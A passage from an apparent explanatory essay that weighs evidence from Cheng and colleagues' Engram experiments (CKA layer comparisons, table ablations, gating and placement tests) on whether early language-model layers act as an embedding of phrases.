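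The second comparison was between the layers of the two models. They ran both on the same texts and collected states at the last tokens of named entities. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the states from two layers, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ record how similar the states are to one another within each layer. The researchers then computed

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

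where HSIC measures how closely two such patterns of similarity match. This comparison doesn't require the two models to use the same directions for the same content, so it avoids the logit lens's trouble with formats. The Engram model's fifth layer matched roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline, and many other layers also matched deeper ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram makes the model effectively deeper.

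This is better evidence that Engram does early what the baseline does gradually, at least for names. But a table of phrases is most useful at the ends of names, so the shift may be much smaller elsewhere. And even if the states are arranged similarly, the rest of the network may not be able to use them in the same way.

Switching the table off in the trained model left only 29 to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. The model evidently relied on the table for facts. But the experiment removed the modules in Layers 1 and 14 together, so it doesn't show how much of this knowledge entered at Layer 1. It also can't separate storing a fact from recognising a name, because a model that no longer recognises the name can't recall the fact either.

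### An embedding of phrases, or something more

The placement experiments are the strongest evidence for treating early layers as an embedding of phrases. Cheng and colleagues took a smaller model with 12 layers and tried a single lookup module at each layer in turn. Layer 1 was best, with a loss of 1.770 compared with 1.808 for the model without a table, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper. Adding four-token keys within the same budget made the model slightly worse. A lookup on two or three tokens is therefore most useful in the early layers, where Pythia 2.8B also combines the tokens of a name and begins to look the name up.

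The gate is the main evidence that early layers do more than embed tokens. Removing it was among the most harmful changes Cheng and colleagues tried. The lookup table also worked better at Layer 1 than at Layer 0, where the gate would have to act before any attention had run. They infer that even one round of attention provides useful context for judging what the table returns. They add that the parallel streams into which their model divides the residual stream haven't yet diverged enough at Layer 0, so context may not be the only reason Layer 1 worked better.

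However, part of the gate's job doesn't require distant context. When two phrases share a row, the last few tokens can be enough to detect that the retrieved vector belongs to the wrong one. The wider text is needed to determine whether "Michael Jordan" means the basketball player or another man of that name. The ablation removes both abilities at once. One could separate them by cutting the prompt to its last three tokens and measuring how much the gate changes.

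The gate doesn't seem to need much context. Splitting the table between Layers 1 and 5 of the 12-layer model gave the second gate several more rounds of attention, but reduced the loss only from 1.770 to 1.768. The single table in Layer 1 had already provided 0.038 of the total 0.040 improvement. The published examples show the gate opening at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", which also suggests that it relies mostly on nearby tokens. But the model computes eight gate values for each token, and the researchers displayed those that best matched such patterns.

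Cheng and colleagues also describe two designs that build phrases into the input. OverEncoding averages phrase vectors with the token embedding before Layer 0, and SuperBPE turns common expressions into single tokens. In their comparison, OverEncoding also improved as its table grew, but Engram improved much more with the same amount of memory. OverEncoding and Engram differ in both placement and gating, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of context either.

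The Engram results support the embedding reading for part of what early layers do, but they don't show that a table can replace those layers. Both large models kept all 30 layers, and Engram's parameters came from experts throughout the network. When Cheng and colleagues varied how spare parameters were divided, the best models had 20 to 25% of them in the table, and performance fell as the table's share approached 100%. A stricter test would remove a few early layers from each model and compare how much performance drops. Early layers would still have some work to do, because a table of short phrases can't supply the number of characters in a line or a name that last occurred a hundred tokens earlier.
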